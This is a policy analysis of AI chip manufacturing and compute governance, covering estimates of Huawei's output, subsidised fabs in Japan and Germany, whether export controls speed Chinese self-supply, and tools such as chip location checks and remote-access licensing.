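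Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips from 2030, which would raise their density without better lithography. Epoch AI reports that Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year, so the plan already creates a new foreign dependence. *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) gives national control over key nodes as the main reason for China's expansion. By the strict definition, China does not yet have that control, because SMIC's advanced lines still need foreign parts and servicing.

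### Why estimates of China's AI chip output differ

Published estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of several, even for the same year.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 in 2025 | Huawei AI chips |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 in 2025 | Huawei AI chips, including those with foreign parts |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 in 2026 | Chips that CXMT's HBM could support |
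| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million in 2026 | Huawei AI chips with any kind of memory |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 240,000 in 2026 | Chips with Chinese-made HBM |

Foreign parts explain much of the spread in the estimates. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from Samsung and largely before an American ban took effect at the end of 2024. The department's figure was far too low if it covered all Huawei chips, but would be more plausible if it covered only those made wholly in China.

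SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI nearly agree on how many AI chips China can make with its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they differ on how many it can make with other memory. In 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected output to fall below a million chips once China ran out of foreign HBM, and thought slower memory was unsuitable for the leading uses. Huawei then designed a version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory, probably from CXMT, and Epoch AI expects it to make 750,000 of them in 2026. Another 510,000 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.

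Chip counts also overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip does much less work. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that, in arithmetic capacity, Huawei's chips equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's equal 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia. The 990,000 chips that could use Chinese memory are each worth about half an H100, so together they equal about 2% of Nvidia's output. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's share will fall from 5.3% in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster.

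SMIC's capacity is just as uncertain. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and called that conservative. But in February 2026 ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put current output at less than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years. The first figure is for capacity and the second is for output, and the sources may define "advanced" differently. Processing also takes eight months, so new machines add to output long after they add to capacity.

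Whether wafers or memory limit China's AI chip production depends partly on this gap. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to wafers, while the two research groups point to memory. A wafer has room for about 140 pieces of Ascend 950 silicon and, at a 35% yield, would provide 25 finished chips. Making 1.5 million chips a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month. Huawei gets 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese commentary. That share would be about 26,000 wafers a month on the SemiAnalysis forecast, far more than the 5,000 needed. On the Nikkei figure it would be at most 8,600, which would be too few if the yield were below about 21%, even if Huawei made no phone chips.

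Memory therefore probably limits Huawei, while wafers limit the smaller designers. Huawei gets 43% of the wafers and its rival Cambricon gets 11%, so thirteen other AI chip companies share the rest with everyone else. The HBM shortage should ease, but Epoch AI calculates that even with an optimistic expansion, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

*China aims to triple AI chip output* (Tomás, 2025) relayed an August 2025 report that China's target was to triple its AI chip output in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double. In September 2026 Huawei brought the launch of its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). The earlier launch will not by itself provide more memory.

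### Japan backs an entrant and a foreign leader

Rapidus, founded in August 2022 by eight Japanese companies including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, aims to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. The founders put in only ¥7.3bn. The Japanese government had committed about ¥1.7tn by the end of March 2025, and that November it planned to raise this to about ¥2.9tn ($19bn at ¥150 to the dollar) by March 2028.

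The technical jump is large because Japan's own logic chipmakers had stopped at about 40 nanometres. Rapidus developed its process with IBM, which does not mass-produce chips itself. Rapidus started a pilot line in April 2025, produced working transistors that July and plans volume production in the year to March 2028. TSMC will be well into mass production of the same generation by then. Rapidus hopes to compete by processing wafers one at a time and delivering small orders quickly.

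The main doubt is whether Rapidus can attract enough customers. Early partners included Tenstorrent, a North American chip designer, and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, neither of which could fill a fab with its orders. In February 2026 Rapidus raised a further ¥168bn from 32 private companies. Together with the founders' money, that equals about 6% of the planned public support. Companies would probably have invested more if they expected to depend on Rapidus.

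The Kumamoto plants carry much less risk. TSMC owns most of the local company, and Sony, Denso and Toyota, which need the chips, own the rest. Japan promised up to ¥476bn for the first fab, which makes chips at 12 to 28 nanometres, on condition that TSMC keep producing for at least ten years. Construction began in April 2022 and volume production in December 2024.

In February 2024, Japan promised up to ¥732bn for TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, which was then planned for older nodes. TSMC has since changed the plan to N3, with production due to start in December 2028. Japan will therefore get a near-leading node only about a year after Rapidus hopes to start, from a manufacturer that already makes it in volume. This weakens the case for Rapidus as protection against a blockade of Taiwan. But Kumamoto would still depend on TSMC's research and engineers in Taiwan for its next process, while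 Rapidus, if it worked, would keep that knowledge in Japan. Both would need ASML's machines.

### Magdeburg, Dresden and European computing

Germany tried to attract a leading-edge plant and a plant for older chips. Intel announced two fabs in Magdeburg in March 2022, and in June 2023 the government promised €9.9bn towards the project, whose planned cost had grown to €30bn. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, admitting that the company had expanded without enough demand. Germany lost time but paid Intel nothing, because the subsidy depended on construction.

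TSMC owns 70% of the Dresden plant, and its customers Bosch, Infineon and NXP, chip companies that supply European carmakers, own 10% each. Germany is providing €5bn of the total cost of more than €10bn. Construction began in August 2024, and the plant should start production by the end of 2027 at nodes between 12 and 28 nanometres. Europe's carmakers ran short of such chips in 2021. The plant will not make AI processors, so Europe will remain just as dependent on Taiwan for them.

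The European Chips Act of 2023 set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030. In April 2025, the EU's Court of Auditors forecast that the share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7%. That September, the European Commission opened a consultation on a revised act, and all the member states signed a declaration in which they asked for goals tied to particular strengths and weaknesses in the supply chain. Dropping production share as a goal would be sensible, because it counts a wafer of simple power chips the same as a wafer of AI processors.

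In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20bn fund to help pay for them. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest in 16 countries. At 2 kilowatts a chip, five sites would draw about 1 GW, which the United States adds in about three weeks. At Bernstein's price of $39.5bn per gigawatt, the fund would cover a little over half of the cost.

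European ownership would prevent Washington from cutting off users by ordering an American cloud company to stop serving them, but most of the chips would still come from Nvidia under American export rules. The withdrawn AI diffusion rule would have capped chip exports to 17 of the 27 EU members, including Poland. A European site could keep running after a cut-off, but its chips would become outdated, like those in the Gulf, so each set of chips would provide a few years of independence.

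### What the public money bought

The table converts currencies at ¥150 and €0.90 to the dollar and uses each plant's expected output at full capacity. For Rapidus, this is an assumed 25,000 wafers a month, which the company hopes to reach about a year after starting. The last column uses assumed wafer prices of $4,000 at the older nodes and $20,000 at 2 nanometres.

| Project | Public money | Planned wafers a month | Public money per monthly wafer | Equivalent in years of full sales |
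|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, first fab | $3.2bn | 55,000 | $58,000 | 1.2 |
| Dresden | $5.6bn | 40,000 | $139,000 | 2.9 |
| Rapidus | $19bn | 25,000 | $770,000 | 3.2 |
| Magdeburg | $11bn promised, none paid | None | None | None |

Germany is paying more than twice as much as Japan for each unit of similar capacity, partly because building in Germany costs more and Japan acted earlier. Rapidus looks very expensive per wafer, but its public funding is close to Dresden's relative to the price of the chips, provided Rapidus fills its fab. At a third of capacity, the public money would equal almost ten years of sales.

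China's spending is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. The three Big Funds total about 687bn yuan ($95bn), but they cover memory, tools and older chips as well as SMIC's advanced lines. Local governments and tax breaks add large sums that nobody has fully counted. China has certainly spent far more than Japan, and unlike Japan it has gained a set of companies that can make a complete AI chip, though a weak one.

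### Whether controls speed up self-supply

Opponents of export controls say the controls push China to build what it would otherwise have bought. If so, Chinese investment should have grown faster after October 2022. The table compares yearly growth rates. Data on machine purchases come from SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, and output figures for 2015 and 2025 come from Wang (2026), *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*.

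| Measure | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of chipmaking machines in China | 28% (2019–22, to $28.3bn) | 32% (2022–24, to $49.6bn) |
| Sales of Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker | 54% (2019–22, to 14.7bn yuan) | 43% (2022–24, to 29.8bn yuan) |
| Chips made in China, in units | 17% (2015–22, to 324bn) | 14% (2022–25, to 484bn) |

None of these shows a clear break, though the Big Fund shows a small one. Its second round was 1.47 times the size of the first. Growth at the same rate would have made the third round 300bn yuan, but it was 344bn.

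How much the controls added to China's machine purchases depends on what would have happened without them. If purchases had kept growing at 28% a year, they would have reached about $46bn in 2024, and the controls would have added only about $3bn. But purchases in the rest of the world fell by about 15% in those two years. If China's purchases had fallen by the same percentage, they would have been $24bn, and the controls would have added $25bn. Much of the increase was also stockpiling of foreign machines, which prepares China for a cut-off but doesn't give it its own tools.

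Huawei provides the best evidence that export controls sped up the building of fabs in China. Its spending on chipmaking machines went from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3bn in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei had bought its best chips from TSMC until American export controls stopped it in 2020, and without them it would have had little reason to build fabs. The timing suggests that these controls drove the spending more than those of 2022 did.

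Beijing had already decided to build its own chip industry when it founded the Big Fund, eight years before the US export controls of October 2022, so state spending continued on much the same path after them. The fund's targets were 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. The research firm IC Insights put the actual share at about 16% in 2020. The state's plans had limited effect because Chinese companies kept buying better foreign products.

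The export controls gave Chinese chipmakers, as well as Samsung and SK Hynix, a reason to test Chinese tools. They also gave chip designers that TSMC may turn away a reason to work with SMIC. China's share of SMIC's sales has risen from 74% in 2022 to 90.8% now. Beijing set the policy of building at home, but the controls gave Chinese suppliers willing customers, which subsidies had largely failed to do.

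China has not caught up despite its greater effort. Patel and colleagues estimate that with unlimited foreign HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million AI chips in 2026, using wafers that SMIC can already produce. This is an upper limit because it assumes Huawei gets all of SMIC's advanced capacity, but it is more than three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make. The controls have probably increased China's spending on self-supply but greatly reduced the number of AI chips that spending produces, at least until CXMT learns to make HBM well.

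Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025, which tested whether easing the controls would reverse Beijing's push for self-supply. Beijing responded by limiting imports, and in September 2026 its new plan for the electronics industry put chip breakthroughs first, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Beijing may have chosen self-supply all along, or the controls may have convinced it that it could never again rely on American chips. The response fits both explanations equally well. Industry observers in Ma's report call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible, whatever Washington does. But the order for 3 million Nvidia cards suggests that the companies would probably go back to foreign chips if Beijing let them.

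## What the new plants and data centres mean for compute governance

Governments have used chips and data centres mainly to protect their own supply or to hold back a rival. The same facilities could also serve compute governance, which means steering or monitoring AI development through control of the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known case for it. AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can measure talent well. Computing power, they argue, has four properties that make it easier to control:

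- It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object and two users cannot have the same computing time.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies control several key steps.

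A government could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce its rules. Sastry and colleagues describe most of their policy ideas as exploratory, and some still need basic research. Their paper came out in February 2024, before companies announced most of today's largest campuses, and those investments have weakened some of the properties more than others.

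### How well the properties have held up

Detection works best on the largest sites. Researchers abroad can estimate the size of a major Chinese data centre. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Researchers know much less about other sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, its map of large data centres still covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they count only verified systems.

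Better chips also make computing power easier to hide, because the same amount needs less electricity. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s draw 140 MW. A GB300 is equivalent to at least two and a half H100s, so 40,000 of them could replace those chips and draw only 80 MW. The Iran war could also make computing power harder to monitor, if the UAE protects its 5 GW campus from attack by spreading it over several sites, some of them underground.

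Export controls can stop a company from owning a chip without stopping it from using one. In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that American rules generally allowed data centres outside China to rent computing power to Chinese customers, so a Chinese company could use a chip in Malaysia that it could not import. Smugglers also evaded the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The controls still denied China a great many chips, but they did not make computing power fully excludable.

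AI computing capacity is hard to measure. Researchers usually convert chips into H100 equivalents by comparing how many simple 8-bit calculations each can do per second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year by that measure, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because that work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. A legal limit based only on calculations per second would miss much of that growth. Chips also appear in sales records before they are in use, since a chipmaker may book a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips start work.

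### Who can cut off whom

The fourth property, concentration, gives some states power over others. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, argue that networks tend to grow unevenly, so that most traffic runs through a few hubs, rather than scattering power across many countries as economists and political scientists once expected. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"), if its domestic institutions allow it. Farrell and Newman tested the argument on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, and on the internet.

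Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, stresses that a hub gives a state bargaining power, so the state may gain from the hub without ever closing it. American chip policy has used licence rules to deny chips and newer customer checks to collect information.

Whether the new fabs spread this power around depends on whether plants can replace each other. If two countries make the same wafers, a buyer that loses one supplier can turn to the other, so neither country can impose a cut-off alone. But if one country makes the machines and another makes the wafers, either can stop production alone.

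| Step | Main companies | States with authority over them or their plants | What planned plants add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia and other mostly American firms | United States | Nothing |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Nothing |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Japan, and more American capacity |
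| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Some packaging in Indiana |
| Packaging of AI chips | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan | United States |

Wafer fabrication and packaging are the only stages of the supply chain that gain a new country, and TSMC would own most of the new plants in both. With more countries involved, a ban on supplying some third country could need more governments to agree. If three states had interchangeable fabs and each had an independent 90% chance of joining the ban, all three would join only 73% of the time. In practice Washington needs fewer governments to agree, because its rules also cover foreign fabs that use American tools and software. Its difficult partner is the Netherlands, which objects to the MATCH Act's reach over ASML. Even with more fabs in allied countries, the chokepoint therefore stays at the chipmaking machines,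 where two governments already share control.

Taiwan's power over American AI companies will hardly change this decade, because most packaging of their chips will stay on the island. The Nexperia dispute in 2025 showed how such dependence works. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China. After the Dutch government took control of its decisions, Beijing blocked exports from the Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of parts.

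Taipei relies on Washington for defence, so it has little reason to do anything similar against it. Its institutions are also weak by Farrell and Newman's standard, since the N-2 rule on TSMC's foreign nodes has no basis in law.

China could hurt others by restricting exports of rare earths and gallium, but it would probably suffer more in a general breakdown in trade. Epoch AI used data on what industries buy from one another to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate covers all chips. For AI chips alone, China depends less on Taiwan because it can no longer buy the best ones there. Farrell and Newman expect the targets of such pressure to look for ways around it, as Beijing did with its chip funds and buying rules.

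### Where the computing power is

Based on customs and production data, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the United States had 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022. China had about 10%, including chips it makes itself, and all other countries together had about 18%.

AI computing power is similarly concentrated by owner, but a data centre's owner and location can be in different countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Amazon data centre in Bahrain counts as American by owner and Bahraini by location. The companies that use the chips may not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

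A single site abroad can involve five parties with different powers.

| Party | Power over chips already installed | Power over the next chips |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Can inspect the site, cut off its power or seize it | Can refuse building permits |
| Owner | Can choose tenants or sell the machines, within licence terms | Decides whether to order |
| Cloud operator | Can identify customers and suspend them within minutes | Decides whether to stay |
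| Chip supplier | Can withhold parts, repairs and software updates | Decides who comes first in the queue |
| US government | Can give orders to American suppliers and operators | Can refuse the export licence |

The parties at Stargate UAE are the Emirati state, G42, OpenAI and Oracle as operators, Nvidia, and the US government. If Washington ordered the American companies to leave, G42 would still have the chips and could run them for years with whatever spare parts it had. If the UAE seized the site, it would get the chips but not the operators' AI models or any legal supply of replacements. Each side can hurt the other, but only the American side can decide what the site will contain in five years.

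Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's AI future, argues that a continent with a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power would be safer, because others would hesitate to restrict its access to AI. Owning chips alone gives little protection, since the country that might restrict access also supplies the chips. A host is better protected if foreign companies depend on sites inside its borders, as OpenAI would in Abu Dhabi.

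### Tools that could follow a chip abroad

The American remote access rule of November 2026 is the most ambitious attempt so far to control how foreign data centres use chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres must check their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them.

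The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals about 760 of them. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The rule leaves room for ordinary business use but very little for training advanced models. Sastry and colleagues had recommended this kind of exemption for small users.

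The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social media site. ByteDance could therefore use a large cluster in Johor to rank videos, but the cluster's operator would need a licence if ByteDance trained an advanced AI model on the same chips. The operator therefore has to know something about a customer's work as well as its identity, and customers may not want to share that information.

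Under the rule, advanced chips now need a licence to enter Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington sees a higher risk of diversion there, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Malaysian buyers had previously needed no licence in practice. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. In these countries, the tenant's alignment therefore now matters more than the host country's.

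Host governments also face penalties if they tolerate evasion of US export rules. The Commerce Department lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the rules as possible penalties. Alignment with Washington then involves enforcement as well as diplomacy, and the enforcement work grows with the number of chips a state hosts.

Nvidia now asks neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, for lists of their customers before it allocates chips, Faisal reports. It can take the chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia can make these demands because its chips are in short supply. If supply caught up with demand, a neocloud could refuse and buy elsewhere, so governments should not rely on these private checks.

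On 30 November 2026 Nvidia also said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks where chips are. Alongside the requirement, it announced a compliance chief who will report to the board as well as to Jensen Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Huang had resigned weeks earlier but was back as chief executive by then. Nvidia will apply the remote-access rule worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and send inspectors to sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

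The location check uses data from the server and the time a signal takes to travel, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes. If a chip answers a trusted computer t milliseconds after a request, and the signal travels at 200 km per millisecond, the distance d between them satisfies:

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 km

A chip that replies to a computer within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 km of it. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer if the reply is genuine. A chip in Johor can reply to a computer in Singapore almost at once, while the same chip in mainland China would need at least 15 milliseconds.

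Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not Johor from Singapore. Nvidia has given no start date for the tool. It covers about 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. A chip's location also does not show who is using it remotely, so both location checks and customer checks are needed.

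The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some check of this kind compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's November announcement supports his account.

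The act is due to become part of the annual defence bill, which was not yet law on 8 December. The Commerce Department would choose among site inspections, company statements and location signals. Company statements would add the least, since a company that diverted chips would sign one too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the committee's March 2026 text asks for "periodic" inspections. Owners can prepare for inspections they know are coming, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits. The objection is sound, though the department could choose surprise visits on its own initiative.

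Rehman also objects that the department would have up to a year to act. Chips exported during that year might never get a tracking mechanism. But computing power abroad is growing so fast that untracked chips would soon matter less. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have since 2024, and the requirement starts at the end of 2027, untracked chips would make up 40% of the total at the end of 2028 and 16% at the end of 2029.

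Such tools produce a lot of information about foreign companies, and Washington would see much of it. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance can leak commercial and strategic secrets, threaten privacy and concentrate power. A host that accepts American tracking software gives up some of the independence it hoped to gain by building its own data centre. The tools will therefore be hardest to introduce in countries that are building data centres to escape dependence, such as the EU members that want gigafactories.

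### Does sunk money resist limits or invite pressure?

Some argue that these investments will make compute governance harder, because companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars will lobby against any limit on AI. Others argue that they will make it easier, because data centres need new chips so often that their hosts will always be open to pressure.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies pressed the White House in September 2026 to remove or weaken the chip provisions in the defence bill. A year earlier, Nvidia had kept a similar measure out with White House support. Faisal reports that Senator Jim Banks told Huang at a hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5m and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, and asked why the company now supported the bill.

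This is weak evidence about sunk capital, because Nvidia and AMD own no fabs and were defending future sales. SK Hynix is a better test, because it had invested billions of dollars in Dalian and still did not get a licence. Data-centre owners have done better, since the United States still exempts server imports from its chip tariff. The exemption suited the government, which wanted them to build, whereas SK Hynix was asking to add capacity in China.

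Owners of existing sites also have reasons to favour some limits. If a government restricts new chips, those already installed become more valuable, as H200 servers did in China. If it restricts how owners may use the chips they have, those chips become less valuable. So owners who have already invested will probably lobby against limits on use, but much less, if at all, against limits on new capacity. Chipmakers would still oppose limits on capacity, because they need orders for their fabs.

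The evidence for pressure on hosts is stronger, since both G42 and Malaysia made concessions to secure American chips. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, a host cut off from new chips would lose 60% of its share of the world's computing power in one year and 84% in two, long before its machines wore out. The machines would still run, so a host that mainly wanted to serve local banks and hospitals could hold out much longer than one that wanted to train advanced models.

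The Washington Institute warned in 2024 that an overprotective American policy could push Gulf states towards adversaries' markets. Those adversaries have little to sell for now, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI computing power to fall to perhaps 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Gulf governments seem to agree, since Hancock says their immediate concern is whether the turmoil at Nvidia will make Washington slower to approve exports.

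Pressure on host countries works only if Washington is willing to refuse export licences, and lobbying affects that willingness. By refusing them, the government could also lose revenue from the duty on H200s and Emirati investment in America. This pressure does not work on the 72% of AI computing power that is in the United States, because chips that stay in the country do not need an export licence. Only American law can limit those data centres, and their owners' lobby is strongest there because they vote, employ people and fund campaigns in the country.

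### What a slowdown would need

Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of computing power. In 2026 people in the industry began asking for something similar. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

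A wait of this kind requires little from fabs, and data centres can keep running because their chips can serve customers in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that a site with one gigawatt of servers costs $8.5bn a year, so leaving it idle for 90 days would waste about $2.1bn. If only a fifth of the site had no other work, the waste would be about $0.4bn. A large company could accept that loss, and would have less reason to fight the rule.

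It is difficult to find out what the chips are doing, because chip counts, power readings and location checks look the same whether a cluster is answering customers' questions or helping to design the next model. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference. Sastry and colleagues also discuss monitoring that reveals the type of work but not its content, and hardware that limits how many chips can work together. Most of this is still in development.

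American law could reach most of the relevant sites, but those abroad are harder to oversee, even when an American company runs them. Washington can order OpenAI to wait wherever its chips are, but American inspectors need the UAE's permission to enter Stargate UAE. Washington has a good opportunity to negotiate access when a buyer needs an export licence, because the host country wants the chips. The July 2026 rule exempted the main buyers in the UAE from licences, so Washington gave up its easiest chance to ask for inspections there.

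A broader slowdown could limit the number of chips that companies make. Because TSMC makes most of them, the United States and Taiwan could enforce the limit together, with Japan joining once the N3 fab in Kumamoto opens. But Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading AI developers did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. These developers could outbid other users for the remaining chips, so a production limit would affect everyone else first. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow within a few years, and a limit would then slow them more directly.

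It would also do the most damage to investors. A fab that could no longer fill its lines might be worth less than it cost, like the fab in the earlier example whose market was closed. Chipmakers and the governments that subsidise them would have strong reason to resist.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover about 82% of the world's computing power, but each country would need to trust the other's figures. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents have been smuggled into China, which has about 2 million in total. The difference of 1.3 million is about as large as the whole one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster. Outside estimates could not confirm that China had declared every chip, so the agreement would need inspections inside China.

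An agreement covering only the largest training runs would be easier to check, because developers put the chips for one model on as few campuses as possible, and satellites can see those campuses. Better links between distant sites would weaken this advantage. So would algorithms that need less computing power, a limit that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

Some proposals would let a government switch off chips remotely. If only Washington could do this, foreign buyers would be taking a serious risk, and Chinese or European suppliers would gain customers. Sastry and colleagues suggest multiparty control, in which several parties must consent to a risky training run. A host country might accept a system that required its own consent. The idea is far from ready, but chips are replaced quickly, so a feature built into new ones would soon cover most of the world's computing power.

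### Rules that last as long as the plants

Companies can plan around a strict rule more easily than one that may change next year. If a rule has the same chance h of reversal every year, it stays in place for n years with probability (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Chance of reversal each year | Still in force after 5 years | Still in force after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% |

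A set of AI chips lasts about five years, while a fab may last as long as twenty. A rule can therefore be fairly reliable for planning a data centre but almost useless for planning a fab.

The United States has a poor record of making agency rules predictable. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the AI diffusion rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The remote-access rule took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so a company trying to predict the next one has to follow at least three parts of the government. Acting quickly does have a purpose, because advance notice lets buyers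 stockpile, as Chinese companies did before earlier controls.

A statute lasts longer because Congress has to act to change it. The tax credit grew to 35% under a new administration, while the grants from the same 2022 law came under attack. But statutes are a bad place for technical limits. A threshold in H100 equivalents would soon be out of date, which is why Sastry and colleagues want regular reviews of what the rules cover. Congress could set the parts investors most need to know, such as the purpose of the controls, the notice period and the right to appeal, and leave the department to update the thresholds on a published timetable.

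Treaties need other governments' consent, so they are slow to agree and harder to drop. Sastry and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls ingredients as well as weapons, as a precedent for governing inputs. States can usually leave arms treaties with three to six months' notice. That would be enough warning for a company waiting to release a model but not for one building a fab, so a treaty on chip production would need a notice period of several years. Before China joined such a treaty, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could agree among themselves who controls tools and servicing, which the MATCH Act now tries to impose on them.

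Governments can also protect plants that already exist. In the earlier example of a memory plant in China, with no upgrades allowed, a standing permission was worth $14bn and a yearly licence $10bn. Washington could give the Korean companies the extra $4bn by granting the standing permission, without allowing them to install better technology. It would lose the ability to threaten closure every December, but that threat also makes the owners look for Chinese machines. The permission would need to be in a statute or treaty to be worth the full amount, because Washington has already withdrawn one like it.

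Protecting existing facilities from new rules can backfire if companies expect it, because they will rush to build before the cut-off date. A short grace period avoids that. Data centres that already exceed the remote-access threshold, for example, have until 17 February 2027, or about three months, to comply. A reasonable compromise for data centres would be a licence that covers the installed chips, with their parts and software, for their whole working life, but not their replacements. The owner could then recover its money, and the government could decide again about every five years.
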